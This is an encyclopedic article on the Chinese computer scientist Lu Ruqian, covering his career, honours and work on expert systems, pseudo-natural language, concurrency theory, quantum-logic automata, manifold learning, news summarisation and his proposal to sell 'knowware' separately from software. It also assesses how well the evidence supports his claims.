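# Lu Ruqian: career, knowledge engineering and views on AI in China

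## Education, career and honours

Lu Ruqian (陆汝钤), who publishes in English as Ruqian Lu, is a Chinese computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the state body that runs many of the country's research institutes. His field is knowledge engineering, the branch of AI that collects and encodes human knowledge so that programs can reason with it. The biographical directory China Vitae describes him as one of the field's pioneers.

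The typical product of knowledge engineering is an expert system, a program that answers questions in a narrow field by applying expert knowledge stored in a knowledge base. In the simplest design, the knowledge base holds if-then rules and a separate general-purpose program applies them. Suppose a knowledge base for pump maintenance has two rules: if the pump vibrates and runs hot, a bearing is probably worn; if a bearing is worn, stop the pump and replace the bearing. A mechanic enters that the pump is vibrating and running hot. The program applies the first rule and adds "worn bearing" to its list of facts. The second rule now applies, so the program prints the advice. The general-purpose program contains nothing specific to pumps, so with different rules it could advise on wheat diseases.

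The rules take the most work, because someone has to get them from a specialist or a book and write them in a form the program can use. Engineers call this step knowledge acquisition, and Lu wrote a 360-page book about it, *New Approaches to Knowledge Acquisition* (1994).

### From Jena to Beijing

Lu studied mathematics at the University of Jena, in what was then East Germany, and graduated in 1959, according to *Ruqian Lu*, the publisher IGI Global's author page (which spells the town "Yena"). He has since spent his career at the Institute of Mathematics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) in Beijing. In 1998 CAS merged that institute with three sister institutes to form the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science. The institute kept its name within the new academy, whose staff list still assigns researchers to it. This is why one source places Lu at the Institute of Mathematics,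 while IGI Global calls him a distinguished professor of artificial intelligence at the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science. Some of his English biographies use "Academia Sinica", which in his case is an older English name for CAS and does not refer to the academy in Taipei that uses the name today.

Lu's published record is easier to follow from the late 1980s on. dblp, a free index of computer science publications, has 98 entries on its *Ruqian Lu* page. The earliest is a 1989 conference paper, with Liu Yinghui and Xiaobin Li, on helping a Chinese-language understanding system acquire its grammar. The latest is a 2025 journal article, published sixty-six years after he left Jena. The index undercounts his work because it mainly covers international outlets and has nothing from his first three decades. It lists 52 journal items, some of them editorials, while IGI Global credits him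 with more than 90 journal papers and eight books.

### Election and prizes

The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected Lu an academician, or member for life, in 1999, forty years after his degree. Academician is the highest academic title in China for researchers in science, according to Wang (2025), in *Science, engineering academies add members*, and the Academy elects new members only every two years. In November 2025 it elected 73 from China, with an average age of 57.2, bringing the domestic total to 908.

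Lu's earliest recorded honour came from the 1978 National Science Conference in Beijing, where China's leaders restored the standing of scientists after the Cultural Revolution. China Vitae lists it as a collective award, so it is little evidence of his own part in the work.

In 1993 Tianma ("heavenly horse"), a software system Lu designed for building expert systems, won a second-class National Science and Technology Advancement Award, a state prize for applied research. According to China Vitae, users in more than twenty fields, including national defence, adopted the system. Lu has also won two first-class awards from CAS.

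In 2003 he received a prize from the mathematicians. The Hua Loo-keng Mathematics Prize commemorates the number theorist who was the first director of the CAS Institute of Mathematics. The Chinese Mathematical Society set it up with the Hunan Education Publishing House, and its first winners, in 1992, included Chen Jingrun, famous for his theorem on Goldbach's problem about sums of primes. The winners' list in the Chinese Mathematical Society's *Hua Loo-Keng Prize of Mathematics* (2023) has Lu in the sixth round, presented at Wuhan University on 31 October 2003. He shared it with Zhong-ci Shi of the CAS institute for computational mathematics. (The list prints the last character of Lu's name as 铨 instead of 钤, which will defeat anyone searching for him in Chinese.)

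The society lists the winners without naming the work each prize was for. Lu's prize is slightly surprising, because most of the other winners are mathematicians in the ordinary sense, while he is known largely for software. But he has also done a fair amount of mathematics, some of it far from knowledge engineering.

### Processes that run side by side

One line of this work concerns programs that run in parallel. Around 1980 the British computer scientist Robin Milner devised an algebra for them, the Calculus of Communicating Systems, or CCS. Write a.b for a process that performs action a and then action b, P + Q for a process that behaves either as P or as Q, and P | Q for two processes running at once. In Milner's standard account an observer records one action at a time. Someone watching two unrelated actions a and b in parallel will therefore note down either a followed by b, or b followed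 by a, and this makes the following equation a law of the algebra:

a | b = a.b + b.a

The law conveniently lets a mathematician unfold any parallel process into a branching set of sequences, but processes that it treats as equal can differ once their actions are described in finer detail. Suppose that a consists of two smaller actions, a₁ and then a₂. On the left-hand side, b can happen between a₁ and a₂, because the two processes are independent. On the right-hand side, b must come before or after the whole of a.

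"True concurrency" models are meant to avoid this by recording which actions depend on which and leaving independent actions unordered. Lu's sole-authored *A True Concurrency Model of CCS Semantics* (*Theoretical Computer Science*, 1993) gives Milner's calculus such a model.

He returned to the subject in a 2010 preprint with Lixing Li, Yun Shang and Xiaoyu Li, which treats process algebra as an abstract data type, a structure defined by its operations and the laws they obey. In 2021 he and Shuhan Zhang posted two papers on Petri nets, a standard true-concurrency model. Petri nets are diagrams of conditions and events in which events that share no conditions can occur independently. By then he was working on a data mining problem, how to find the fragments that recur often across a collection of nets or within a single very large one.

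### Automata without the usual logic

In a second line of work, mostly with Yun Shang and Xian Lu, Lu Ruqian studied how the theory of computation changes when its underlying logic changes. An automaton is a simple abstract machine that reads a string of symbols, moves from state to state, and accepts or rejects the string. In a standard automaton, each possible move either exists or does not, so its truth value is 1 or 0. The truth values can instead come from quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed in 1936 for statements about quantum measurements. Propositions in that logic correspond to subspaces of a vector space. "And" (∧) is the intersection of two subspaces, and "or" (∨) is the smallest subspace that contains both.

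Because the distributive law fails, two natural ways to compute the degree to which a machine accepts a string can give different results. For example, a machine might read one symbol by a move of value p and then have two ways to read the next symbol and accept, with values q and r. Working step by step gives p ∧ (q ∨ r), while working path by path gives (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r). In ordinary logic these are equal. But if p, q and r are three different lines through the origin of a plane, q and r together span the plane, so the first formula gives p. Since p meets each of the other two lines only at the origin, the second formula gives zero, meaning the machine does not accept the string at all.

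A lot of automata theory depends on regrouping terms in this way, including the standard proof that every nondeterministic automaton (one with several possible moves at a given point) has a deterministic equivalent. Anyone who builds the theory on quantum logic has to check which theorems still hold.

Shang, Lu and Lu worked with an "unsharp" version of quantum logic, which covers imperfect measurements. It is even weaker than the sharp version, because a proposition and its negation need not exclude each other. If a noisy detector's "yes" has value 0.9 and its "no" has value 0.1, the two have 0.1 in common, whereas a clean yes and no have only 0 in common.

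The papers progress from simpler to more powerful types of machine. A 2009 article introduces automata based on unsharp quantum logic. A 2012 article covers finite-state automata and pushdown automata, which add a stack memory, and a 2015 article covers Turing machines, the general model of a computer. Two more papers, from 2007 and 2017, study the algebraic structures underlying such logics. All of this work is theory about logic and computation, not a design for a quantum computer.

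### Straightening out curved data

The most recent line of research applies differential geometry to machine learning. It is based on the observation that data with many coordinates often vary in only a few ways. For example, a million-pixel photograph of a head is a point in a million-dimensional space. But if the head only turns, its angle accounts for every difference between the photographs, so they lie along a curve. More generally, such data lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, called a manifold. Manifold learning means trying to recover that surface and describe it with a few coordinates.

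Common methods treat each small neighbourhood of the surface as flat. This goes wrong where the surface bends sharply, because no flat layout keeps all the distances, just as orange peel tears when pressed flat.

Yangyang Li and Lu took up a tool from pure mathematics here, in *Applying Ricci flow to high dimensional manifold learning* (2019). Ricci flow is an equation that Richard Hamilton introduced in 1982 and that Grigori Perelman later used to prove the Poincaré conjecture. It changes the metric g, the rule that assigns lengths on a surface, according to the surface's curvature:

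∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here Ric(g) is the Ricci curvature, one measure of how the space bends. The flow shrinks regions of positive curvature and expands regions of negative curvature. For example, an ordinary round sphere of starting radius r₀ shrinks so that its radius at time t satisfies r² = r₀² − 2t. On less regular shapes, the flow tends to spread curvature more evenly. It is attractive for data analysis because one can deal with the curvature before reducing the number of dimensions, so that assuming flat neighbourhoods does less harm.

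Related papers by the two apply the idea to metric learning, which fits a measure of distance to the data instead of choosing one in advance. In 2023 they worked with Chaoqun Fei, Chuanqing Wang and Hongming Shan to extend it to deep neural networks. The 2025 article, with Fei as first author, uses a "geometric evolution method" to learn discrete structures from unlabelled data.

It is hard to tell how much of this work is Lu's own. He is the sole author of the 1993 paper, but Shang, Xian Lu, Li or Fei is the first author on all the quantum-logic and geometric-learning papers that dblp lists for him. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, with a senior researcher listed later.

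### Collaborators and journals

Lu's most frequent co-author is Zhi Jin, who specialises in software requirements, the statements of what a program should do. She took her doctorate elsewhere, under Hu Shouren. The dblp bibliography lists 21 joint publications by Jin and Lu from 1995 to 2012. The first is about writing requirements in pseudo-natural language, a restricted form of Chinese or English with fixed sentence patterns that a computer can compile into a knowledge base. Later ones deal with knowware, Lu's name for a module of computer-readable knowledge that is sold and replaced separately from software.

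Eight of those 21, published between 2005 and 2012, have Kedian Mu as first author, and most of the eight deal with contradictions in requirements. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if a customer's sales department and its engineers disagree on a single point, a program that reasons over their combined document can derive any conclusion. Mu, Jin, Lu and their colleagues looked for ways to measure how inconsistent a set of requirements is, and to merge conflicting sets by giving some requirements priority over others.

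Songmao Zhang appears on 13 entries between 2002 and 2022. She and Lu wrote a book on the automatic generation of computer animation (2002) and a paper on computer-aided design of ancient Chinese architecture (2012). Zhang also co-wrote much of the work on big knowledge, Lu and his co-authors' term for very large bodies of structured knowledge that meet stated criteria. Cungen Cao joined them on one such paper in 2020, about a programmable platform for large stores of knowledge. Cao and Lu also contributed to a 2008 survey of AI in China.

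Xindong Wu, a data-mining researcher, brought Lu into a national project on knowledge engineering with big data. Their 2017 article with four other colleagues describes the project, which was to run for 54 months with 15 institutions and 45 million yuan in funding. Wu and Lu wrote together again on big knowledge in 2019 and on the future of large language models in 2023.

Lu also collaborated outside his main research area. With Caiyan Jia and Lusheng Chen, he worked on finding motifs in DNA, which are short patterns that recur across sequences with a few letters changed. This is harder than searching for a word because the pattern is not known in advance and may not appear exactly in any sequence. In their 2010 and 2011 papers, the pattern's length is also unknown.

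IGI Global describes Lu as editor-in-chief or co-editor of about ten journals. He wrote the opening editorial of the *International Journal of Software and Informatics* in 2007, and between 2003 and 2008 he co-wrote introductions to AI research in China for several international journals. Some of his writing and editing reflects his German connections. With Jörg Siekmann and Carsten Ullrich he edited the papers of a Chinese-German workshop on cognitive systems, held in Shanghai in March 2005. In 2011 he and Martin Wirsing introduced a collection on the work of the Munich computer scientist Manfred Broy, and in 2015 he marked his friend Bernd Krieg-Brückner's 66th birthday by dedicating a paper on a new process calculus to him.

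## Turning textbooks into expert systems

Much of Lu's work has aimed to make knowledge acquisition easier. He thought neither of the usual sources, experts and books, worked well. In *Knowware*, Lu (2007) writes that experts were often unwilling to cooperate or unable to summarise what they knew. He adds that programs that read technical literature had a limited range and were normally about 70% correct.

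He cites no test for that figure, so it is best taken as a practitioner's estimate. But it explains why he didn't simply feed books to a program. If the program got 30% of the sentences in a 5,000-sentence manual wrong, the knowledge base would contain 1,500 errors, and someone would have to check it against the whole manual to find them.

### Tianma

Lu's prize-winning toolkit Tianma, "Heaven Steed" in the English titles of the time, left the choice of knowledge source to the engineer and supplied the rest of the machinery. Lu (1991), in *The Design Philosophy of the Expert System Development Environment "Heaven Steed"*, names four distinguishing features:

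- several ways of representing knowledge, with several inference engines (the programs that apply it)
- a set of complementary tools for acquiring knowledge
- tools for building and managing user interfaces
- practical mechanisms for integrating the parts

The standard engine was for classification problems, in which a program decides which known category a case belongs to, as in diagnosing a fault. According to Zhuang Yueting and He Zhijun's *Normal Inference Machine* (1991), users could choose among several forms of knowledge and methods of reasoning, or define their own reasoning model. Tianma could also learn from examples. Jin Haidong's *The Automatic Knowledge Acquisition of "Heaven Steed"* (1991) describes how it learned background knowledge, added rules incrementally and refined its knowledge. For the second version, Lu and Qi Weiguo wrote a generator of natural-language interfaces,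 which they present in *The Natural Language Interface Generation System of "Heaven Steed" Version 2* (1991).

These papers belong to a set of twenty from 1991, and the last six each describe an application. Three of the applications forecast weather: typhoons, rainstorms around Yueyang and autumn cold waves around Chifeng. The others analyse oil-well drilling data, locate disease in the nervous system and advise tourists in Changsha.

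The typhoon system took its rules from data instead of from a forecaster. In *An Expert System for Typhoon Forecasting* (1991), Mao Wenji and Jin Haidong applied machine learning to the Central Weather Observatory's historical records of typhoon tracks. The system used the resulting rules to forecast a storm's position and path continuously. The rainstorm system, which Zhang Jianqing and colleagues describe in *An Expert System of Forecasting the Rainstorms in Yueyang District* (1991), ran on Tianma's standard engine.

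There is good evidence that people other than Lu built working systems with Tianma, but it is much less clear how well those systems performed. The "more than twenty fields" that China Vitae credits to Tianma and, to some extent, the 1993 national award show how widely Tianma spread, but not how many people used the systems or how accurate their forecasts were.

### Editing the book to suit the computer

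Tianma did little to help an engineer whose source of knowledge was a book. Lu had already worked on that problem in CUSAGA, a system that extracted knowledge from technical Chinese texts. *Computer-Aided Grammar Acquisition in the Chinese Understanding System CUSAGA* (Lu, Liu and Li, 1989) concentrates on the part of the system that acquired a semantic grammar, whose categories are kinds of meaning, such as disease or symptom, instead of nouns and verbs. The program built this grammar semi-automatically with a user's guidance. The whole system was about 12,000 lines of Pascal.

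In CUSAGA the user helped fit the grammar to the text. Pseudo-natural language, Lu's restricted Chinese or English, does more or less the reverse: the designer fixes the grammar and an editor changes the text to fit. Lu builds and uses such a language roughly as follows:

1. The designer lists the kinds of statement that the field needs. For a mathematics textbook these include defining a concept, proving a theorem and setting an exercise.
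2. The designer collects the sentence patterns that express each kind of statement, keeps one and drops the rest. A definition might always take the form "if A, then B is called C".
3. The designer writes a grammar for combining the patterns, and a compiler that recognises them.
4. An operator scans the book, and an editor changes its sentences slightly so that they follow the patterns.
5. The compiler turns the edited text into a knowledge base, and the engineer joins that to a shell, the part of a knowledge-based program that stays the same when its knowledge is replaced.

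A domain expert can then run test cases on this rough system and correct it. Lu calls this a rational division of work between human and computer. The human does the light editing and final checking, and the computer does the long job of extracting and organising.

His own example is a definition of red blood cells: if the colour of the blood cell is red, then the blood cell is called an erythrocyte. The compiler matches this to the pattern "if A, then B is called C", where A is a condition, B is the broader concept and C is the concept being defined. It therefore records an erythrocyte as a blood cell that meets the condition "the colour of the blood cell is red".

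The computer can now answer "What is an erythrocyte?" and "What do we call a blood cell when its colour is red?" It stores and matches the condition as a string of words, without representing what "red" or "cell" means, so it would work equally well with "if the glim of the wug is dax, then the wug is called a blicket". It could not answer "What colour is an erythrocyte?", because nothing in the program identifies part of the condition as a colour.

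To get that answer, the designer adds another pattern, "colour of A is B", and specifies that colour is an attribute of physical objects. Each added pattern lets the compiler extract finer detail but makes the language harder to parse. In Lu's scheme, the possible languages range from meaningless strings of symbols to full natural language, and the designer picks one in between that suits the application. His encyclopedia entry *Text Mining by Pseudo-Natural Language Understanding* describes this as a trade-off between information gain and the feasibility of parsing.

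Lu builds the languages in layers so that each new subject doesn't need a new language. A core layer, which makes up most of the patterns, serves all subjects. A domain layer holds a field's technical expressions, and a small jargon layer holds those of a particular group of users. Moving from medicine to engineering should therefore require replacing only part of the domain layer.

I think the weak point is the word "slightly" in step 4, because textbook authors deliberately vary their phrasing and put definitions in subordinate clauses. If an editor has to recast most sentences, the compiler is only organizing knowledge that the editor has already extracted. Lu doesn't say how many sentences needed changing or how long a book took, and the case for the method depends heavily on those numbers.

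### One formula, three systems

Lu sums up the architecture in a formula:

ICAX = CAX shell + X knowledge base

ICAX stands for "intelligent computer-aided X", where X is anything a computer can help with. If X is design, joining a computer-aided design program to a knowledge base about design gives an intelligent design system. The shell contains the calculation, reasoning, user models and interface. Under this formula, one team can build the shell carefully, once, while another produces knowledge bases for it, provided both follow the same standard.

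An engineer can replace the knowledge base and keep the shell, but not the reverse, because the knowledge base is written for a particular kind of shell. Lu later generalised the replaceable knowledge base into knowware.

He and his colleagues tried the approach in three systems.

| System | Input | Output | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONBES | Medical books, edited into restricted Chinese | Expert systems for medical consultation | Someone seeking medical advice |
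| Tianfeng | Textbooks, edited into restricted Chinese or English | Teaching programs with lessons and exercises | A student |
| PROMIS | Descriptions of a field and of a particular business | Management information systems | A business manager |

CONBES, short for "Construct Book Expert System", came first and followed the method most directly. Its compiler turned the edited book into a hierarchy of frames, which are records with named slots for a concept's properties. An existing expert system shell provided the rest of the system.

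Besides answering questions, Tianfeng ("heaven bees") produced exercises, marked the answers and revised the teaching program to suit the individual student. Its Chinese version, Kongzi (Confucius), and its English version, SELKAS, shared a knowledge base and working program and differed only in their interfaces. This is some of the better evidence for the formula, since it shows that the stored knowledge did not depend on the language of the book.

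PROMIS departs furthest from the textbook idea and uses two pseudo-natural languages. Experts in a line of business describe it in the first, and the compiler makes a knowledge base from their text. A manager then uses the second to describe a particular company's aims, organisation, resources and activities. If the manager writes that the company keeps spare parts in two warehouses, the knowledge base might add that warehouses need stock records and reordering, and PROMIS would put both facts into the software requirements. It then turns the requirements into a program that runs. This approach is attractive because managers usually know their company much better than they know what software they need.

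Lu's account of the three systems contains no test results. It gives no error rate for the medical advice, no comparison of Tianfeng's students with others, and no count of companies that ran software from PROMIS. It shows that the team built the systems and how they worked, but not whether they outperformed the alternatives.

### From a children's story to a film

The most ambitious use of restricted language was in animation. In *Automatic Generation of Computer Animation*, Lu and Zhang (2002) explain that they watched children's cartoons on television every evening and came to see them as a chance to apply AI. They wanted to automate the whole process, from the text of a children's story to the finished film.

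The idea had a precedent in *Story driven animation* (1987), which describes a system with three modules. One worked out actions the story left unstated, one placed the actors and set the stage, and one generated the movements. Lu and Zhang's system, SWAN, also planned the camera work, lighting and colour.

A story leaves out most of what a film has to show, so SWAN added the detail in stages. It started with a story in a limited form of Chinese and worked out who did what to whom, using commonsense knowledge to check the story and resolve ambiguities. It then planned the plot and divided it into acts and scenes. A "director" stage chose the general style and rhythm, and later stages turned these choices into camera movements, lights, positions and paths. Because an animator has to draw a definite number of people when a story mentions "a crowd", the book includes an algorithm for estimating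 how many.

The commonsense knowledge came from a store called Pangu. Lu reports that inference became at least ten times more efficient when the team stored Pangu's contents as relational tables instead of in their original form. This is one of the few measurements in this part of Lu's work, and it concerns speed, not whether audiences could follow the films. The project continued for some time, and *Automatic 2D animation generation* (Liu, Zhang and Lu, 2014) proposes a technique for producing two-dimensional animation from a user's story.

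### Summarising a million news stories

By 2019 Lu was working on text that nobody had edited for the computer. In *Knowledge-guided Unsupervised Rhetorical Parsing for Text Summarization*, Hou and Lu (2019) describe a system that summarises Chinese news by selecting clauses from it. They used 1,009,231 documents in 15 subject areas, such as finance, sport and health.

The system relies on rhetorical structure theory, which treats a text as a tree of related parts. In "the match was cancelled because the pitch was flooded", the cancellation is the nucleus, or main point, and the flood is the satellite, which supports it. Larger passages are related in similar ways, up to the level of the whole article. A program can use this tree to summarise the article by selecting nuclei before satellites.

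First, the system extracts keywords for each subject area and sorts them into three types: agents (such as "China" or "Microsoft"), influencing factors (such as "risk") and tendencies (such as "increase"). Some of the sorting is unexpected. In the finance list, for example, "investor" is an influencing factor, not an agent. The system keeps a clause only if it contains both a factor and a tendency. If the clause has no agent, the system takes one from a neighbouring clause.

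Next the summariser has to build the tree. Hou and Lu had no Chinese texts with hand-drawn trees to train it on, so they used 385 English *Wall Street Journal* articles that specialists had annotated. They trained a neural network to map Chinese and English passages into the same numerical space, so that relations learned from English could be applied to Chinese. One classifier predicts whether two neighbouring passages belong together, and another identifies the relation and the nucleus. Repeating this from the bottom up produces a tree for the article. The summariser then alternates between the two main branches, taking the most important remaining clause each time, until it reaches the length limit.

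The news collection has no human-written summaries to compare with, so Hou and Lu devised a "faithful score". It combines a summary's overlap with the headline, its share of the article's keywords and named entities, and the repetition between its clauses. Their method came first at every length:

| Summary length | Opening sentences | TextRank | Integer linear programming | SummCoder | Hou and Lu |
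|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of text | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| 20% of text | 72.8 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| 50 words | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| 100 words | 73.6 | 75.4 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 86.3 |

(The word limits here are the ones in the paper's table. Its text gives them as 100 and 200.)

The system leads SummCoder, the best rival, by between 2.3 and 3.8 points, but some of that lead is built into the scoring method. Summaries score higher if they contain keywords from the same lists that the system uses to decide which clauses to keep, while the rival methods choose sentences without those lists.

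The weights in the score are also doubtful. Hou and Lu fitted them by linear regression on an older collection that does have human summaries, giving each human summary a target of 100. They mention no poor summaries with lower targets. If there were none, a formula that returned 100 for any text would fit perfectly. Hou and Lu also report no accuracy for the trees and no ratings by readers, and in the abstract they claim only performance "comparable" with existing methods.

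### Does anyone still need to edit the book?

The 2019 system did not use the editor, but it only had to choose clauses, which is easier than turning them into rules. Pseudo-natural language is based on the assumption that a person must rewrite the text before a computer can turn it into rules.

Not everyone accepted this, even in the 1990s. *Acquiring Knowledge From Encyclopedic Texts* (Gomez, Hull and Segami, 1994) describes SNOWY, a program that read unedited articles from the *World Book Encyclopedia* and answered questions about what it had learned. But SNOWY covered only the diets, classification and habitats of animals, while Lu's method could in principle handle any subject for which someone would design the patterns and edit the books. Cungen Cao, who had worked with Lu on CONBES, still had people prepare the text years later. In *Extracting and Sharing Knowledge from Medical Texts*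 (2002), he describes a framework in which knowledge engineers put encyclopedia text into a formal language before a compiler reads it.

Language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce it, have since made most of the editing unnecessary. A current model can turn the definitions on an ordinary page of a medical textbook into if-then rules, largely regardless of whether the author wrote "is called" or "is known as", or just put the term in brackets. Lu's method relied on an editor to reduce many phrasings to one meaning, which these models learn to do from their training text.

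Lu's compiler records only what matches its sentence patterns, so an engineer can trace each entry back to a sentence in the edited book. But a language model may drop a condition, such as "except during pregnancy", or add a fact from its training that isn't in the book, and the faulty rule will look just like a correct one. For a medical system, someone still has to check the rules against the book. An expert could do this in the final stage of Lu's procedure, which already has an expert try the rough system on test cases.

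## Knowware: selling knowledge separately from software

Once an expert has checked a knowledge base, other people may want it, including some who already own a program that could use it. Lu thought they should be able to buy the knowledge base on its own. He called this idea knowware and began publishing on it in 2005. His 2007 book is the fullest account.

### From a shell to a product

In CONBES, Tianfeng and PROMIS, Lu's group had already separated the shell from the knowledge base. Lu extended the idea to application software in general. He argues that any such program has a core of domain knowledge, such as knowledge about tax, medicine or hotels, and that the rest is a fairly stable shell. If one team can develop and replace the core without another team having to change the shell, the core can be sold as a separate product.

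Lu's group designed all three systems around a replaceable knowledge base, so they are weak evidence that other programs can be divided as neatly into a knowledge core and a shell. In most software the domain knowledge is scattered through the code, and Lu asks developers to gather it into one place. Even once separated, a core will have no buyers unless several companies' shells accept it.

Lu also had a legal motive. Patents protect knowledge in manufacturing, but copyright in a program doesn't protect the knowledge inside it. A competitor can study how a program schedules deliveries and write new code that uses the same method. Lu proposes a "knowledge patent" on each knowware module, with watermarks to help enforce it. He doesn't say what the patent would cover, how long it would last or what would infringe it. This is a serious gap because much of the knowledge he has in mind is public,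 and it is hard to see how a company that encoded tax law, for example, could stop a rival from doing the same.

### What counts as knowware

Lu defines knowware as a read-only module of knowledge, in a form a computer can use, that meets six conditions:

- **Independent:** its production, sale and use don't depend on any particular hardware or software.
- **Commercial:** it is a commodity for sale.
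- **Suitable for computers:** it consists of code that a program can interpret.
- **Standard:** all its input and output interfaces follow a national or international standard.
- **Documented:** it comes with a specification of its functions, use, maintenance, interface standard and version number, and with a licence or patent declaration.
- **Embeddable:** it can go into software as code or into hardware as circuits.

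*Beyond Knowledge Engineering*, a 2006 paper by Lu and Jin, adds that knowware has no built-in control mechanism. It cannot run by itself, as Lu and Jin (2008), in *从基于知识的软件工程到基于知件的软件工程* ("From knowledge-based to knowware-based software engineering"), make explicit. This excludes an expert system, which includes the program that does the reasoning. An ordinary knowledge base doesn't qualify either, because it usually comes with a management program and an interface that fits only one system. The knowledge bases that Lu built for his own shells come closer:

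| | Knowware | Lu's replaceable knowledge base | Ordinary knowledge base | Expert system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a control program | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Has a standard interface | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Works as a plug-in | Yes | Only in certain shells | No | No |
| On sale as a product | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Knowware also differs from software in purpose. Developers write most software to solve a stated problem and revise it when customers want something else. A knowware module changes when the knowledge changes, and its buyers may find uses for it that its maker never considered. Lu's example is a chemistry module that could serve a student course, an encyclopedia or a drug factory. He expected chemists to write it, sometimes with a knowledge engineer's help.

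### When the tax law changes

Lu's clearest example is a program for managing taxes. Suppose the law taxes income above 30,000 at 20%, and parliament raises the rate to 22%. In an ordinary program the rate may appear in several places, so the supplier has to find each one, test the result and ship a new version. In Lu's design the program looks up the rate in a knowware module, and the user just installs a new module. He expected tax departments to publish each new law on paper for people and as knowware for computers.

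This works well as long as the new law has the same structure as the old one. But if parliament instead introduces a deduction for each day worked at home, someone has to change the shell, because the program doesn't collect the number of days and has nowhere to store it. Lu allows for slight changes to the shell, but he doesn't estimate how often they would be needed, and the savings depend on that.

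Modules can also depend on each other. Lu points out that local tax law depends on national tax law, so a change in national law can make a local module wrong even if the local council has done nothing. He proposes a diagram of such dependencies to help designers decide what to put in each module.

Lu and Jin also describe how to replace a module while the program is running. The system blocks access to the old module, saves the state of any requests in progress, installs the new module and resumes. The user can approve each replacement or authorise the system in advance to replace modules automatically.

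### Isn't all software knowledge?

When Lu presented knowware at a conference, a listener asked how he could separate out one part of software and call only that part knowledge, when all software is knowledge. Lu agreed that software is knowledge. He cites the late Xiwen Ma, who described software as condensed and crystallised knowledge, and adds that hardware is knowledge too, since a computer's circuits embody its instruction set.

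Lu replies that the parts have different roles. Application knowledge serves the user directly, while support knowledge works in the background to make the application knowledge usable. Computers already separate the two, since users can change programs without changing the instruction set, which is support knowledge. Lu wants the same separation inside the program.

He also distinguishes knowledge by how often it changes. Frozen knowledge is in the stable parts of software, such as an operating system, and active knowledge is in the parts that change frequently. Only active application knowledge is a good candidate for knowware, and it should be useful to more than one program, or packaging it isn't worthwhile.

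This answers the listener. Everything in a car is a car part, but only some parts are worth selling as spares. But the reply doesn't provide a reliable way to separate application knowledge from support knowledge. A tax program's rule for rounding to the nearest cent is application knowledge if the law requires it, but arguably support knowledge if the programmer just found it convenient, even though the code is identical.

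The two distinctions can also conflict. In another of Lu's examples, the owner of a teaching program finishes the junior mathematics course and replaces it with the senior one. The learner's needs have changed, but school mathematics hardly changes, so although it is application knowledge, it is frozen by Lu's other test.

Knowledge can also change too often to be made into knowware. In Lu's design for an airline ticket office, the timetable and the airline's regulations become knowware, but news of flight changes remains an external source because it changes most often. His design method ranks components by how much application knowledge they hold, how often that knowledge changes and how much they depend on other sources. This seems workable for a team designing one system, but two companies could reasonably divide similar programs differently, and then neither company's modules would fit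 the other's shell.

### Furnace, crystal and spiral

Lu describes three life cycle models for producing knowware. Each yields a "knowledge crystal", an organised body of knowledge that still needs work before anyone can sell it. He compares crystals to the half-prepared fish and pork in a restaurant kitchen, and knowware to the finished dish. A crystal normally covers one discipline and changes continuously, while knowware may combine several disciplines and comes out in versions.

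The furnace model is for sources that arrive in batches, such as textbooks. The system breaks these into small elements and keeps them in a large knowledge base, like molten metal. When an order arrives, it takes out the relevant elements and organises them. Tianfeng worked this way, assembling a course for each student from textbooks it had already processed.

The crystallization model is for knowledge scattered across a huge collection. Lu imagines someone searching the National Library for everyone who helped build their city, and gradually adding each trace they find to an overall picture. The work never ends, because new facts keep appearing and old ones go out of date. A "knowledge pump" brings in new material, while a "knowledge kidney" removes obsolete material and resolves contradictions in favour of the more reliable source.

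The spiral model covers knowledge that comes from experience. Lu adapted it from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's 1995 account of how companies turn unspoken know-how into explicit knowledge and back. For example, a shop might apply a discount rule, collect sales data, look for patterns and revise the rule. Lu recommends this model for private knowware, which holds a company's confidential rules and is not sold on the open market.

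He works out the knowledge pump in the most detail. His version applies the sentence patterns of pseudo-natural language to the web:

1. The pump looks for text that web authors have tagged by subject, for instance with a "software" tag.
2. Because authors may tag the same thing differently, it also uses the standard sets of tags that fields such as chemistry and medicine have developed.
3. It matches the tagged text against patterns such as "X is a Y" and "X includes Y and Z", stores the matches and discards everything else.

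From a short passage about software, Lu's pump would extract a definition, a division into three classes and examples of each class.

But the pump has no editor to make sentences fit the patterns, as his textbook method did. The patterns miss a page that says "there are three kinds of software" instead of "software is classified in". Most web authors also didn't tag their text by subject. Lu demonstrates the pump only on a passage that fits his patterns, so it's unclear how much it would extract from real pages.

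### Mixware

Mixware is software with knowware embedded in it. Knowware has no control program, so it does nothing until another program reads it. Lu calls such programs "knowledge middleware". They search a knowware module, translate it into another format or apply it to a case.

In his object-oriented design, a knowware object contains only data, while an ordinary software object also contains methods, the procedures that act on the data. Before the program runs, the system copies the necessary methods from the middleware and joins them to the knowware object. It can do this once, when it loads the program, to save running time, or before each run, to save space.

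For complicated mixware, Lu proposes that three teams develop the software, the knowware and the middleware in parallel. He pictures them climbing down a wide ladder with three handrails. If a team traces a bug to another team's work, the other team has to climb back up and fix it.

Lu's preface says that separate teams can develop the shell and the knowledge base without communicating, provided both follow a rigorous standard. This is in tension with his ladder model, in which the teams exchange information at every stage. Perhaps a standard could eventually replace most of that contact, but none existed.

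### The forecast and what came of it

Lu predicted that the software industry would split in two. Software companies would sell shells, tools and middleware, and knowware companies would sell the knowledge. Hardware, software and knowware would support information technology equally. He called this split information technology's third liberation, after computing separated from electronics and software separated from particular machines. His precedent was the early 1980s, when customers bought a personal computer from IBM and the programs from other companies. He also made knowware the core of a "fourth industry", after agriculture, manufacturing and services, whose development might determine a country's overall power.

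Lu acknowledged that computers were still poor at extracting knowledge from books and the web, where it is often ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Knowware would also be harder to check than software. A tester can compare a program's outputs with the right answers for the problem it solves, but knowware has no single problem to solve. Nobody can readily check every entry in a huge database, or tell whether it is all up to date. Lu proposed an independent centre to certify modules. The industry would also need standards for connecting knowware, middleware and software, which he expected to take a great deal of work.

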